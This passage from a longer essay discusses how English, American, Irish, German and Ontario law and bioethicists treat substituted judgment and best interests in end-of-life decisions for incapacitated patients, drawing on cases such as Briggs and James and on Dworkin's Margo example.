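The fifth item deliberately includes most of what an American surrogate would call substituted judgment. In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the first case under the Act to reach the UK Supreme Court, Lady Hale traced section 4 to a 1995 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The Commission had wanted a best interests test with "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'", including any altruism the patient would have shown. Lady Hale stressed that the test is still best interests, with the patient's preferences as an important component. For example, she said it cannot be in a patient's best interests to be given food he dislikes when equally nutritious food is available.

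The list has no order of priority. A doctor must consider the patient's wishes, but the list doesn't specify how much they should count against, say, ten more years of life, so the courts had to work that out.

English courts rejected substituted judgment most clearly in cases about money, where the doctrine had begun. In *In re P (Statutory Will)* (2009), a judge called the Mental Capacity Act a radical departure from previous practice. A court making a will for an incapable person must now decide for itself what is best for that person, which may not be what the person would have done. A decade later, Law Journals' *PBC v JMA & ors* (2019) reported a ruling that there is no expectation that giving away surplus wealth during one's lifetime is in one's best interests. In *Whitbread*, by contrast, Lord Eldon had been ready to assume that a rich man would want to help his relatives.

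### M, David James and Paul Briggs

Three cases show how the weight given to the patient's own view has changed. All involve patients in a *minimally conscious state*, who have some awareness, often slight or intermittent. Because of that awareness, the court had something to weigh, which it did not in Bland's case.

In 2003 viral encephalitis left a 43-year-old woman known as M in a coma, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan's case note, *W -v- M and S and A NHS Primary Care Trust* (2011). Doctors at first diagnosed a vegetative state and later found that she was minimally conscious. According to 39 Essex Chambers' summary, *W v M* (2011), she had no functional communication and felt pain, though not constantly, and she seemed to enjoy music and massage. Her family asked the Court of Protection to allow her feeding to stop. The Official Solicitor and the local health authority opposed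 the request.

Mr Justice Baker accepted everything the family told him about M's views. When her grandmother and father went into nursing homes, she had said that she would not want to live like that or depend on others, and that she wanted "to go quickly". When Bland was in the news, she had thought it better to let him die. But the judge held that it would be wrong to give these statements significant weight. She had never considered the withdrawal of feeding from someone minimally conscious, she had left no valid advance decision, and after eight years in that state nobody could know how she now felt about her life. He refused the application, relying on findings that M had some positive experiences and that a planned programme of stimulation had a reasonable prospect of extending them (judgment excerpted on the legal blog ObiterJ, 2011).

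M's remarks closely resemble the retired surveyor's. A doctor following this judgment would probably put the surveyor on the ventilator, and her son would have no power to stop it.

In *James*, by contrast, the family wanted treatment and the doctors did not. David James was a professional musician of about 68 who went into hospital in May 2012 with a minor problem and caught an infection there. Over the next seven months he had a stroke, a cardiac arrest and repeated organ failure, and he remained on a ventilator. He could still recognise his wife and kiss her, smile over a newspaper, and apparently enjoy videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked for a declaration that, if he deteriorated, it could withhold three treatments: strong drugs to raise his blood pressure, kidney support, and cardiopulmonary resuscitation. His family said he had been determined to beat his cancer and would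 feel the same way about this illness.

The trial judge refused the declaration because Mr James's family life was "of the closest and most meaningful kind" and it was too soon to rule the treatments out. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision after Mr James's condition became much worse, and he died on 31 December 2012. Two of the appeal judges gave his views a limited role. Sir Alan Ward held that his wishes must give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden began with his wishes, but thought that a court in any doubt about them should assume he would act as a reasonable person would, and that a reasonable person would refuse the treatments.

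The Supreme Court agreed with the outcome because of the new medical evidence, but rejected both lines of reasoning. Lady Hale wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view", so decision-makers should try to put themselves in this patient's place and ask what his attitude would be. She read the medical terms the same way. The official code of practice allows doctors to withhold treatment when there is "no prospect of recovery", and she took recovery to mean a return to a quality of life that Mr James himself would regard as worthwhile, even if it fell far short of good health. But she added that the patient's wishes need not prevail, that his views may have changed under the strain of illness, and that a court cannot order doctors to give a treatment they think wrong, because a capable patient could not do so either.

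Paul Briggs, a police officer and Gulf War veteran, was injured on his motorcycle on the way to work in July 2015. Seventeen months later he was minimally conscious and medically stable, with an average life expectancy of nine or ten years. His doctors wanted six months of specialist rehabilitation. His wife, supported by his mother and brothers, wanted the tube feeding to stop. In *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* (2016), Mr Justice Charles of the Court of Protection assumed that rehabilitation would succeed as well as the doctors could realistically hope. Mr Briggs would then be happy, enjoy some things, and be able to choose between a red and a blue T-shirt. He would not regain the capacity for complex decisions, would need 24-hour care, and would not understand what he had lost. The judge had to decide whether the feeding should stop even though he accepted that Mr Briggs's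 life would be contented and valuable.

The judge first made findings about Mr Briggs's attitudes when he had capacity, and then asked what a man with those attitudes would decide if he had heard all the evidence in court, including evidence on points he had never thought about. When his wife's mother was dying and refused a feeding tube, Mr Briggs had told his wife that he would never want one. A few months before the accident, he had watched a television programme about a man on life support and was adamant that he would want the machine turned off. He had seen serious road accidents as a traffic officer and had lost colleagues in the army, so he knew something about death and injury. None of his remarks concerned a minimally conscious state, but the judge was sure beyond reasonable doubt that Mr Briggs would have found even the best outcome intolerable and refused the feeding.

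Mr Justice Charles then had to weigh this finding against what he called the very strong presumption in favour of preserving life. He held that when a patient's decision on so personal a matter can be established with sufficient certainty, it should generally prevail. He added that judges should not count the presumption twice, first to doubt what the patient would have wanted and again in the final balance. He thought that Mr Justice Baker had given too much weight to M's lack of an advance decision. Nobody could know M's present views, but that is true of every patient who cannot communicate and was no reason to ignore her past ones. He concluded that continued feeding was not in Mr Briggs's best interests.

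### How different are the results?

The Court of Protection insisted in *Briggs* that it was not applying a "what P would have done test", P being the Act's term for the person without capacity. In that case, though, substituted judgment would have produced the same result for the same reason. The amount of proof a court demands can matter more than the standard it names, and the result might have been harder to reach in some American states. Michigan's court in *Martin* required proof that the patient had decided to refuse treatment in the same or highly similar circumstances. Mr Briggs, who won under England's best interests standard, had never considered the circumstances he ended up in, so he would probably have lost in Michigan even though its declared standard was the patient's own wishes.

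Some differences remain between the English best interests test and substituted judgment. Mr Justice Charles gave the example of someone with a history of damaging investments who would probably make another if they could. An English court may decline to make it for them, but a surrogate bound by substituted judgment would have to invest. The English test also suits people like Joseph Saikewicz and John Storar, who never had capacity.

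By the calculation used for *Cruzan*, stopping treatment carries little expected harm if the patient would almost certainly have refused it, however bad a wrongful death would be. So *Briggs* was easier to decide than it looks once the judge had made his finding. He deliberately did not say how sure a court must be in other cases, so it is less clear what happens when the evidence of a patient's wishes is good but not overwhelming. The surveyor's son has two consistent kinds of evidence, her remarks and her conduct after the hip fracture. But a court might be fairly confident without being sure, and the presumption in favour of life could then decide the case.

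Decisions made on the ward, without going to court, may also be less patient-centred than those made in court. *Quality statement 4* from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England, tells staff to find out the person's past and present wishes, values and beliefs wherever possible. But Mr Justice Charles accepted that doctors, who cannot test evidence as a court can, will often reasonably give "great and probably determinative weight" to medical and ethical considerations when they disagree with a family. Mr Briggs's wife had publicly funded lawyers, and the judge thought it would have been almost impossible for her to present her family's case without them.

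English courts have also begun to give weight to wishes that patients express while they lack capacity. *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (Series, 2016) discusses *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, in which a judge went to meet a man who was refusing an amputation. Mr B lacked the capacity to refuse and would die without the operation, but the judge held that operating against his will was not in his best interests. The court respected what Mr B wanted at the time, which strict substituted judgment might not have done.

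### The disability convention

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. Legal capacity means the standing to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. States must also have safeguards against abuse, and these safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences"; the article does not mention best interests.

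In 2014 the committee of experts that monitors the treaty published its interpretation, General Comment No. 1. The committee distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning decision-making skills, which vary between people and from day to day. In its view, poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity. It concluded that states must abolish systems in which someone else decides based on the person's "objective" best interests, and must replace them with support for the person's own decisions. If nobody can establish what the person wants after significant efforts, the decision should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

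On this reading, English law breaches the convention because the Mental Capacity Act lets others decide for anyone who fails a test of mental ability, and requires them to decide in that person's best interests. General comments carry authority but do not bind states, and not all governments accept this one. Canada and Australia had already stated when they joined the convention that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

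For an unconscious patient, the best interpretation of her will comes close to substituted judgment, since the only evidence is what she said and did before. The surveyor's son would reach the same answer under either standard. The standards differ when the patient is awake. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker considers what she would choose without the illness, whereas the committee's standard concerns her as she is, so what she shows she wants now is direct evidence of her will.

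The usual objection to following a person's will and preferences is that they may be unclear, may conflict, or may put the person in danger. A woman with severe anorexia may refuse food and also say that she wants to live. A man in a psychotic episode may refuse the drug he asked for last month when he was well. The standard has no rule for choosing between such conflicting wishes. If a delirious patient pulls out the drip that is treating her infection, respecting that preference, which she would not remember if she recovered, could kill her.

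Defenders of the convention distinguish a person's will, meaning their settled values and commitments, from their preferences, meaning what they are inclined to do at the moment. When the two conflict, they interpret the convention as giving priority to the will, so helpers may feed the woman with anorexia or treat the delirious patient to carry out their own will. They also argue that a diagnosis should not remove the freedom everyone else has to take dangerous risks and make mistakes.

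This is a good answer for the delirious patient, whose settled wishes are easy to infer. It is weaker for the woman with anorexia if she has been ill for twenty years, because her illness may have shaped her values too. An outsider who decides which values are really hers is making the kind of judgment that the committee wanted to remove. The convention also doesn't define the two terms, so the distinction is an addition to its text. If a person's will has never been discernible, the answer gives little guidance, and an interpreter will look at comfort, distress and pleasure, much as an English judge would. The convention does change the order of the process, because the interpreter must first try to find out what the person wants and help them express it.

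### Ireland, Germany and Ontario

Ireland has moved furthest towards the convention. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, most of which came into force only in April 2023, abolished the nineteenth-century wardship system, in which a court took over a person's affairs. The Act has no best interests test. Anyone who intervenes must, as far as practicable, give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences, where these can reasonably be determined, and must take their beliefs and values into account. The Act provides three levels of support. A decision-making assistant helps the person gather and understand information, a co-decision-maker decides jointly with them, and a court can appoint a decision-making representative for someone who cannot decide even with help.

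The third arrangement is still substitute decision-making and depends on a finding about mental capacity, so Irish law does not fully satisfy General Comment No. 1. The Act also requires those who intervene to act in good faith and for the person's benefit. That duty gives them some grounds for resisting a dangerous preference, but depending on how the courts read it, it could also restore the best interests standard in practice.

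German law comes closest to pure substituted judgment. Under provisions that Parliament added to the Civil Code in 2009, a representative, appointed by a court or chosen by the patient, must first check whether a written directive fits the situation. If no directive fits, the representative must establish the patient's actual treatment wishes or *presumed will* and follow them. The presumed will must rest on concrete evidence, such as earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions, and other personal values. It is not enough for the representative to say that nobody would want to live like this. The rules apply whatever the type or stage of the illness, so there is no equivalent of New York's list of grave conditions. A court has to approve a life-threatening refusal of treatment only if the doctor and the representative disagree about what the patient wants.

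Ontario's Health Care Consent Act of 1996 separates the two standards that English law blends. If a substitute decision-maker knows of a wish, even a spoken one, that the patient expressed while capable and at least 16 years old, they must follow it if it applies to the circumstances. If they know of no such wish, or it is impossible to follow, they must decide in the patient's best interests, considering the patient's values and beliefs and the expected benefits and harms of the treatment.

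In England a spoken refusal of life-sustaining treatment is evidence for a judge to weigh, but in Ontario it can be binding. If Mr Briggs had lived in Ontario, the question would have been whether "never want a feeding tube", said about a woman dying of cancer, applied to a man who might recover some awareness. Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, a tribunal, can permit treatment that a patient refused in advance if the likely result is now significantly better than anyone would have expected when the patient spoke, and the patient would probably consent if capable.

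## What does "what the patient would have chosen" mean?

When Mr Justice Charles asked what Paul Briggs would have chosen, he imagined a man who had heard all the evidence in court. He might have reached a different answer if he had imagined, for example, Mr Briggs as he was on the morning of the accident. Anyone who asks what a patient would have chosen is asking about a partly imaginary person, and has to decide what that person is like.

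"If she could decide, she would refuse" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something false were true. Philosophers often analyse counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Barnbaum (1996), in *Euthanasia and counterfactual consent*, uses the example "If kangaroos had no tails, they would fall over." On this analysis, the sentence is true if kangaroos fall over in the world most like ours in which they have no tails. Similarly, what a patient would choose is what she chooses in the world most like ours in which she can decide.

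### Choosing for the condition she is actually in

Taken literally, this method can give absurd results. In 1983 the philosopher Edward Wierenga gave the example of Brother Fox, who had approved of switching off respirators only when the patient was deeply unconscious and beyond hope. If Fox had been able to decide, he would have been conscious, so by his own principles his respirator should have stayed on.

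The New Jersey court in *Quinlan* had tried to avoid this difficulty by imagining Karen Quinlan lucid for a moment and aware that she would soon relapse. But a patient who has just recovered miraculously might reasonably hope to do so again and ask to stay on the machine. Nagasawa sets out this argument, which is Wierenga's, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*.

Barnbaum's solution is to separate the person who makes the choice from the condition the choice is about. She compares the sentence "If I were six feet tall, I would be taller than I am." It makes sense only because "than I am" refers to the speaker's real height, not to her height in the imagined world. Read the same way, the claim about a patient becomes:

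*If she were able to consent, she would consent to this treatment for herself in the condition she is actually in.*

Barnbaum (1999), in *Interpreting Surrogate Consent using Counterfactuals*, reformulates the standard in reply to Wierenga, who had concluded that surrogates should use best interests instead. Under her formula, we imagine a conscious Fox deciding what should happen to the unconscious Fox in the hospital bed, and we infer his decision from his remarks about Quinlan. The last phrase of the formula is essential. Barnbaum first tried a version in which the patient consents to what should happen in the nearest world where she is comatose, but that world might not be the real one. She then tried consent covering every world in which the patient is comatose, which was too broad, because hardly anyone would agree to die if their death would destroy the planet.

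Nagasawa accepts a similar repair for patients like Fox but not for patients like John Storar, who never had capacity. Nobody can describe the nearest world in which Storar could decide, or how he would reason there. There may also be several equally near worlds in which he decides differently. According to the philosopher David Lewis, a claim about what would have happened is true only if it happens in all the nearest worlds. If Lewis is right and Storar's decision varies among those worlds, it is false both that he would have refused the transfusions and that he would have accepted them.

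Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making*, thinks the problem is more general. He argues that we often cannot settle whether a claim about what a patient would have chosen is true, and that we are under strong pressure to interpret such claims charitably and accept them. When a daughter says that her father would never have wanted this, for example, a doctor with no evidence either way will find it hard to contradict her.

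### Which facts about her change?

Barnbaum's formula specifies the condition that the choice is about, but not what the person choosing is like. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that this gap leaves the usual wording of substituted judgment too indeterminate to give surrogates much, if any, guidance. The wording requires the imagined patient to be competent, but doesn't specify how competent she is, what her beliefs, values, commitments and mood are, or the circumstances in which she decides.

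*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) lists several ways to interpret what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate could imagine the patient as she was when she last had capacity, or at the height of her powers. The surrogate could also ask what the patient would have done given her general personality, or under better conditions than she ever enjoyed. For a man who was bold at 40 and fearful at 75, these interpretations could lead to different decisions about the same operation.

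One reply is that the possible-worlds method already requires us to change as little as possible. In the nearest world where the patient can decide, she has regained her capacity but is otherwise the same, including her fears and her mistakes. This identifies a choice, but there may be no good reason to follow it.

Suppose a 58-year-old bus driver has told her husband several times that she would never go on a ventilator, but never put this in writing. Her uncle spent his last months on one, and she believes that nobody who goes on a ventilator ever comes off. A severe infection has now left her unconscious and unable to breathe adequately on her own, and she will die today without a ventilator. Her doctors expect her to need it for about three weeks and then to wake with her mind intact, but the infection has damaged her spinal cord and she will probably never walk again. She has spent most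 weekends hillwalking, and once said that a wheelchair would finish her.

Her husband can imagine at least three versions of her:

| Version of the patient | What he imagines | Her likely answer | Evidence from her own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she was | She can decide, but still believes that ventilation is always permanent | No ventilator | Her repeated refusals |
| Correctly informed | She also knows that she should come off it in about three weeks, and what the infection has done to her spine | Yes, but stop if the doctors become certain that she will never walk | The reason she gave for refusing, and her remark about wheelchairs |
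| Informed and used to disability | She has also lived in a wheelchair for several years | Yes, whether or not she will walk | Almost none |

All three answers can be correct at once. Adding a condition to the "if" part of a true counterfactual can make it false. For example, "if I struck this match, it would light" may be true although "if I soaked this match and struck it, it would light" is false. So the husband and a doctor could agree on every fact about the bus driver and still disagree about what she would choose, because they have different versions of her in mind.

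Each step also relies more on the husband's own judgment. To know what she would say as she was, he only has to remember. To work out what she would say if correctly informed, he has to decide whether permanence was her real objection or the reason she gave for a horror of machines. The final version requires him to imagine years she has not lived. Many people adjust to disabilities they once dreaded, but some do not, and his view of whether she would adjust may depend on how much he wants her to live.

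More information and experience can also lead a patient to choose less treatment. A man who asked for every possible attempt at resuscitation because he believed it nearly always works might decline it once he knew how often it fails.

### How far should the surrogate go?

If the bus driver were conscious, a doctor would correct her mistake before accepting her refusal, which is the point of informed consent. Her husband treats her in much the same way if he asks what she would choose without the mistake. But no doctor would tell a conscious patient that her refusal will count only after she has spent some years in a wheelchair. A surrogate who asks what she would choose after adjusting to disability is setting that condition. If the aim is to give unconscious patients the same respect as conscious ones, this is a good reason to ask only what she would choose if she were correctly informed.

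Broström also favours some idealization. He thinks surrogates should ask what the patient would have decided if she had known the relevant facts, thought the matter through and been free of undue influence. But this idealization has no sharp limit. A good doctor might tell the bus driver that many people in wheelchairs are glad to be alive, or introduce her to one of them. These facts are relevant and might change her mind. Her husband has to guess how persuasive she would have found them, and if he imagines a persuasive enough conversation, the informed version of her will give the same answer as the version that has adjusted.

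A doctor could also suggest ventilating her now and asking her when she wakes. Broström mentions a possible standard like this, under which the surrogate makes the decision that the patient will later ratify. It is attractive for the bus driver, because her refusal rested on a mistake and she should recover her capacity. It is less attractive as a general standard, because the treatment itself helps bring about the later approval. She might be glad to have been saved even if her refusal had been fully informed, and doctors may not override an informed refusal on the ground that the patient will probably be grateful.

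The more a surrogate idealizes the patient, the harder it is to explain why the answer should have the authority of her own decision. Broström and Johansson, in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, argue that the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices do not seem to apply to hypothetical ones. Making choices develops a person's judgment, often feels good, and makes the person accountable for the result, but none of this happens when an unconscious patient's choice is only imagined. Another usual reason is that people know their own interests best. This may give the surrogate grounds to trust what the patient actually said, but those grounds weaken as the surrogate replaces her beliefs and experience with invented ones.

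*Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* makes a related criticism of the possible-worlds repairs. It accepts that they may get around the logical puzzle but argues that they show too little understanding of why substituted judgment matters morally. A surrogate who knows why the patient's hypothetical choice matters will also have some idea of which version of the patient to consult. Three proposals start from the question of why that choice matters and answer it differently.

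### The endorsed life

Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, distinguish what a patient would choose from what her values support. People usually choose in line with their values, so predicting a patient's choice is a useful way to estimate what her values support. But a surrogate has no reason to copy the mistakes a patient would make. A patient who habitually misjudged probabilities would probably misjudge the risks of an operation too, and a surrogate would not show her respect by repeating that error.

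Phillips and Wendler's main example is a woman who always avoided needles and now needs intravenous antibiotics. She would refuse them if she could decide. They think the surrogate should first find out why. If she refused injections because her religion forbids invading the body, the surrogate has a strong moral reason to refuse the antibiotics too. But if she had a phobia that she thought baseless, regretted and never managed to overcome, her predictable refusal is no reason to withhold the drug, because she did not want to live that way.

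On this account, the surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the influence she wanted to have on other people. If her values changed, the surrogate should follow the latest ones she held while she had capacity. Her family's interests count as far as she cared about them.

Phillips and Wendler justify this by distinguishing two meanings of respect for autonomy. One is leaving people free to make their own decisions, wise or not, which is impossible when the person is unconscious and left no instructions. A hospital that left such a patient untreated in a corridor would not be interfering with her, but it would not be respecting her freedom either. The other is helping people's lives go according to their own plans, which a surrogate can still do. This explains why the surrogate should care about the patient's past without pretending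 that the patient is choosing now.

The account also covers the bus driver's mistake about ventilators. Her husband can set aside her refusal because it did not express any value that the ventilator would violate. On this account, he also has no reason to consult an imagined version of her who has adjusted to a wheelchair, because she never held that woman's values. He has to consider the life she did value, in which walking mattered a great deal. He must judge whether it mattered for its own sake or because it took her outdoors with her friends, which she might still manage in a wheelchair.

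Several options may fit a patient's values equally well. Phillips and Wendler regard this as an advantage, because a surrogate who knows that there may be no single right answer has less to feel guilty about. But the surrogate still has to pick one of those options, and the patient's values provide no basis for the choice. When the decision is about life support, the surrogate will probably rely on their own values or on a view of the patient's welfare.

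It is also much harder to know whether a woman approved of avoiding needles than to know that she avoided them, especially if she never discussed it. A relative who dislikes one of her preferences may be tempted to decide that she never endorsed it. For example, a son might attribute his mother's refusal of surgery to low spirits when she meant it. The usual form of substituted judgment makes her refusal harder to dismiss, because the son has to admit that she would have refused. Surrogates who use the endorsed life approach should therefore require some sign from the patient herself, such as an expression of regret, before they dismiss something she consistently chose.

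### Authenticity

Dresser (2015), in *Substituted judgment in real life*, describes Phillips and Wendler's approach as the latest in a series of attempts to give the substituted judgment standard an adequate theory. Brudney (2009), in *Beyond Autonomy and Best Interests*, had already looked for a different basis, arguing that the question "What would the patient choose?" gets its moral force from authenticity (being true to the person), not from autonomy or best interests.

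A surrogate following Brudney tries to choose treatment that continues the life the patient led. This kind of authenticity carries less weight than an actual decision by a capable patient. The surrogate also has to consider the patient's best interests and the interests of her family, and either may outweigh authenticity. Brudney allows that an authentic choice may rest on false beliefs or poor reasoning, and that it might then be right to do what is best for the patient instead.

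This allows a surrogate to admit that the bus driver would have refused the ventilator without having to refuse it for her. Phillips and Wendler object that people do not always value the lives they lead. They describe a man who loved his family but became angry and ignored their interests under the stress of medical decisions, and always apologised afterwards. Continuing the life he led would mean ignoring his family again, which nobody, including him, has a reason to want.

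Brudney's later refinement of the idea partly meets this objection. According to Bioethics Today, his 2025 article rates patients on four scales: how steady their values were over time, how well the values fitted together, how far the patient affirmed them on reflection, and how committed the patient was to them. The angry man's habit would rate low on reflective affirmation. Brudney contrasts a devout, lifelong Jehovah's Witness with a recent convert who is not very devout and has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion. Under the usual standard neither should receive one, but Brudney thinks the refusal is close to decisive only for the lifelong believer.

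That seems right as a claim about evidence, since a recent convert might easily have changed his mind. It is more troubling as a claim about authority, because if the convert were awake, doctors would have to accept his refusal however shallow his faith. Brudney answers that a choice the convert never makes does not have that authority, so his surrogate may give it less weight. The scales do not show how much less, so two surrogates who both rated the convert low on all four could still disagree about whether to allow the transfusion.

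### Substituted interests

In 2010, Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed a "substituted interests" model, in which the surrogate asks what would be best for the patient rather than what she would choose. As Phillips and Wendler describe it, the surrogate considers her as a unique individual, in light of her authentic values, her wishes and her real interests. The surrogate treats an advance directive as evidence of what is good for the patient.

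This model merges the three steps that surrogates usually follow in order, so they no longer have to decide when the evidence has become too limited for substituted judgment. Relatives can also answer its question about the person in front of them. A husband who has no idea what his wife would say about ventilators may know very well what she enjoys and what frightens her. But Relias Media's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* reports that the model's proposers think studies are needed to show whether it serves patients' values better and relieves surrogates of unnecessary burdens.

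The substituted interests model leaves open how to weigh a patient's values against the rest of her good. Phillips and Wendler give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who very much wanted to live his life without ever receiving blood products. Under the endorsed life approach, he gets no transfusion. Under substituted interests, they argue, the surrogate would have to balance the harm of violating his faith against the years of life he would gain, and might refuse blood for an old man but accept it for a young one. Sulmasy and Snyder dispute this account of their model. Even so, any standard that treats a person's values as one part of his good needs a way to compare them with the other parts, and people who share the standard can disagree about the comparison.

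### Are these still substituted judgment?

We can test the three proposals by imagining that the surrogate knows what the patient would choose, and that the choice follows from values the patient held firmly and had thought about. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate must not do something else even if it would be better for the patient, because the standard exists to protect exactly this kind of choice.

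The endorsed life approach passes this test. Surrogates may depart from a predicted choice only for the sake of the patient's own values, so the approach is substituted judgment with the patient's mistakes and regretted impulses corrected. Substituted interests fails because the decision ultimately depends on what is best for the patient. It is a best interests standard that gives serious weight to the patient's values, much like section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act as Lady Hale interpreted it in *James*. Authenticity also fails, since Brudney lets a patient's welfare or her family's interests outweigh it, though his reason for asking what she would choose is not simply that the answer benefits her. His later work moves closer to best interests if authenticity is, as he suggests, part of a person's good.

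The classification depends partly on what makes a life go well. If a person's good consists entirely in living by her own values, the endorsed life approach and substituted interests will always recommend the same treatment. Phillips and Wendler accept that the two will often agree, but expect them to differ where something is good or bad for a person regardless of her values. For example, if pleasure and company are good for everyone, they count in favour of treating the bus driver even though she thought she could not bear life in a wheelchair. Her husband would have to weigh them under the substituted interests model, but under the endorsed life approach they matter only if they had a place in the life she wanted.

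## What counts as a patient's best interests when past values and present contentment conflict?

Under the best interests standard, a surrogate weighs the burdens of treatment against its benefits. The comparison is easiest when treatment is visibly harming someone whose wishes nobody knows. Johnson and Cerminara (2025), in *Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment*, describe such a case from Florida. Lizbeth Young, 70, had advanced dementia after a lifetime of mental illness. She had lost touch with her family, and nobody could tell the court what she would have wanted. Nurses fed her through a tube in her nose, but she was malnourished, bleeding from the gut and covered in skin ulcers, and she was a poor candidate for the surgery that a permanent tube requires. In 2020 a judge allowed her public guardian to stop the feeding.

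In most cases the surrogate also needs a view about what makes this patient's life go well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional "reasonable person" version of the best-interests standard took hold because people mainly used the standard when they knew little about the patient. A surrogate who knows more can be more specific. Suppose a woman has never been able to make complex medical decisions but loves to paint, and one of two treatments would make her hands shake. The surrogate has a good reason to choose the other. This resembles substituted judgment, but the surrogate is not reconstructing her choice, because she never had the capacity to make one. The surrogate may also overrule something she values if following it would destroy other things she values.

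The usual complaint about the best-interests standard is that "best" is vague and impossibly demanding. Taken literally, it would stop parents from spending money on one child that another child could use, and stop surrogates from enrolling patients in most clinical research, which seldom offers the patient the greatest possible benefit. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman replies that people use the standard for several purposes. It can set a threshold for state intervention, as when a court takes a child away from neglectful parents. It can express an ideal for policy. For practical decisions, it requires only a choice that informed, reasonable people would find acceptable in the circumstances. The complaint that the standard demands too much applies to the ideal, which nobody has to achieve in every case.

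Her reply is weaker against a second complaint, that the standard lets in the decider's own values. Thaddeus Pope, a law professor whom Johnson and Cerminara quote, says that applying it is "necessarily somewhat mediated by the surrogate's own values and attitudes". Nearly everyone dislikes pain, but many people with chronic pain want life-prolonging treatment and others in the same pain do not. Asking what reasonable people would accept rules out eccentric decisions, such as refusing morphine because suffering is good for the soul. It was enough to decide Lizbeth Young's case, since hardly anyone would want to go on as she was. It helps little when reasonable people disagree about what is good for the patient, as they do about a contented person with dementia who once asked not to be kept alive.

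### Margo and her earlier decision

The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, visited and wrote about. Her memory was badly damaged, but Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while she had capacity, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure but which will probably kill her if untreated. Dworkin argued that her doctors should let her die, both out of respect for her autonomy and because it is best for her.

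Dworkin had worked out the autonomy argument several years earlier in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he asked why we should respect choices that are bad for the people who make them. One answer, which he called the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejected it because we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking, or giving up a treatment so that someone else can have it. He preferred the integrity view, that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. A person with serious dementia can no longer do that, so autonomy gives doctors no reason to follow her present choices. But she was shaping her life when she decided, years ago, how it should end. Dworkin called the continuing authority of such decisions *precedent autonomy*.

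Dworkin considered a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood. He thought that if the man loses his nerve at the last moment and begs for a transfusion, doctors should give it, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, Dworkin thought that giving it would violate his autonomy even if he begs for it, because he no longer has the capacity to change his mind. He thought the same of patients with serious dementia, whose earlier refusals would stand even if they now plead to live. He admitted that this view was austere and that doctors might have humane reasons to treat such a patient anyway, but said that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy.

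Dworkin's argument is weakest where it moves from the Jehovah's Witness to Margo. The deranged Witness will recover and learn what his doctors did, whereas Margo will never regret her antibiotics. Dworkin's first case shows that future regret is not enough to justify ignoring a competent man's plea, but regret could still matter when the man is deranged.

Precedent autonomy also covers fewer patients than one might expect, because Dworkin required that the patient had actually made a decision that contemplated her present circumstances. Her relatives' inferences about which choice would best fit the way she lived do not count as such a decision. The surveyor's remarks about nursing homes would therefore probably not qualify. Dworkin thought such inferences were only evidence of a person's best interests, and he thought it somewhat misleading to treat substituted judgment and best interests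 as independent tests.

### Experiential and critical interests

The second argument, that dying of pneumonia is best for Margo, is the more surprising one. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, reconstructs its steps, which with Dworkin's assumption about identity are roughly these:

1. People have *experiential interests* in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain or boredom. They also have *critical interests*, which come from their judgments about what makes a life good.
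2. Critical interests matter more than experiential ones to how well a person's life goes.
3. A critical interest can be satisfied even if the person never knows it.
4. Margo can no longer form critical interests, and her directive expresses one that she formed when she could.
5. She is still the same person, so that interest is still hers.

Dworkin concluded that doctors do the best for Margo by satisfying her old wish, although her present enjoyment counts for something.

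Many people accept the third step in other settings, though it sounds odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cared about preserving his beautiful wooden boat. After he dies, it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake, even though he will never enjoy it, but his interest in the pleasure of sailing ends when he dies.

The second step of the argument is more open to objection. Critical interests may generally matter more than pleasures, but that does not mean each one outweighs every pleasure. Someone might refuse treatment in advance because she is horrified by dementia, or because she has a mild wish to spare relatives she does not much like. It would be strange if the mild wish outweighed years of happiness. A judgment about a whole life can also favour treatment, since a happy final period may improve that life. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer’s,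 Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, defends enforcing directives in general. But he thinks that when a directive is vague, a surrogate may make a new judgment about the patient's life as a whole and consider what her character as a person with dementia adds to it.

### Dresser's reply

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser answered that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She had already criticised the law's reliance on past preferences in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), which argued that people deciding about future care judge by the abilities and activities that make their lives worthwhile at the time. Their idea of a good life may change as their abilities do, but patients who have lost capacity cannot revise their decisions to match. Directives also lack up-to-date medical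 information and the discussions with family and doctors that help people work out what they want.

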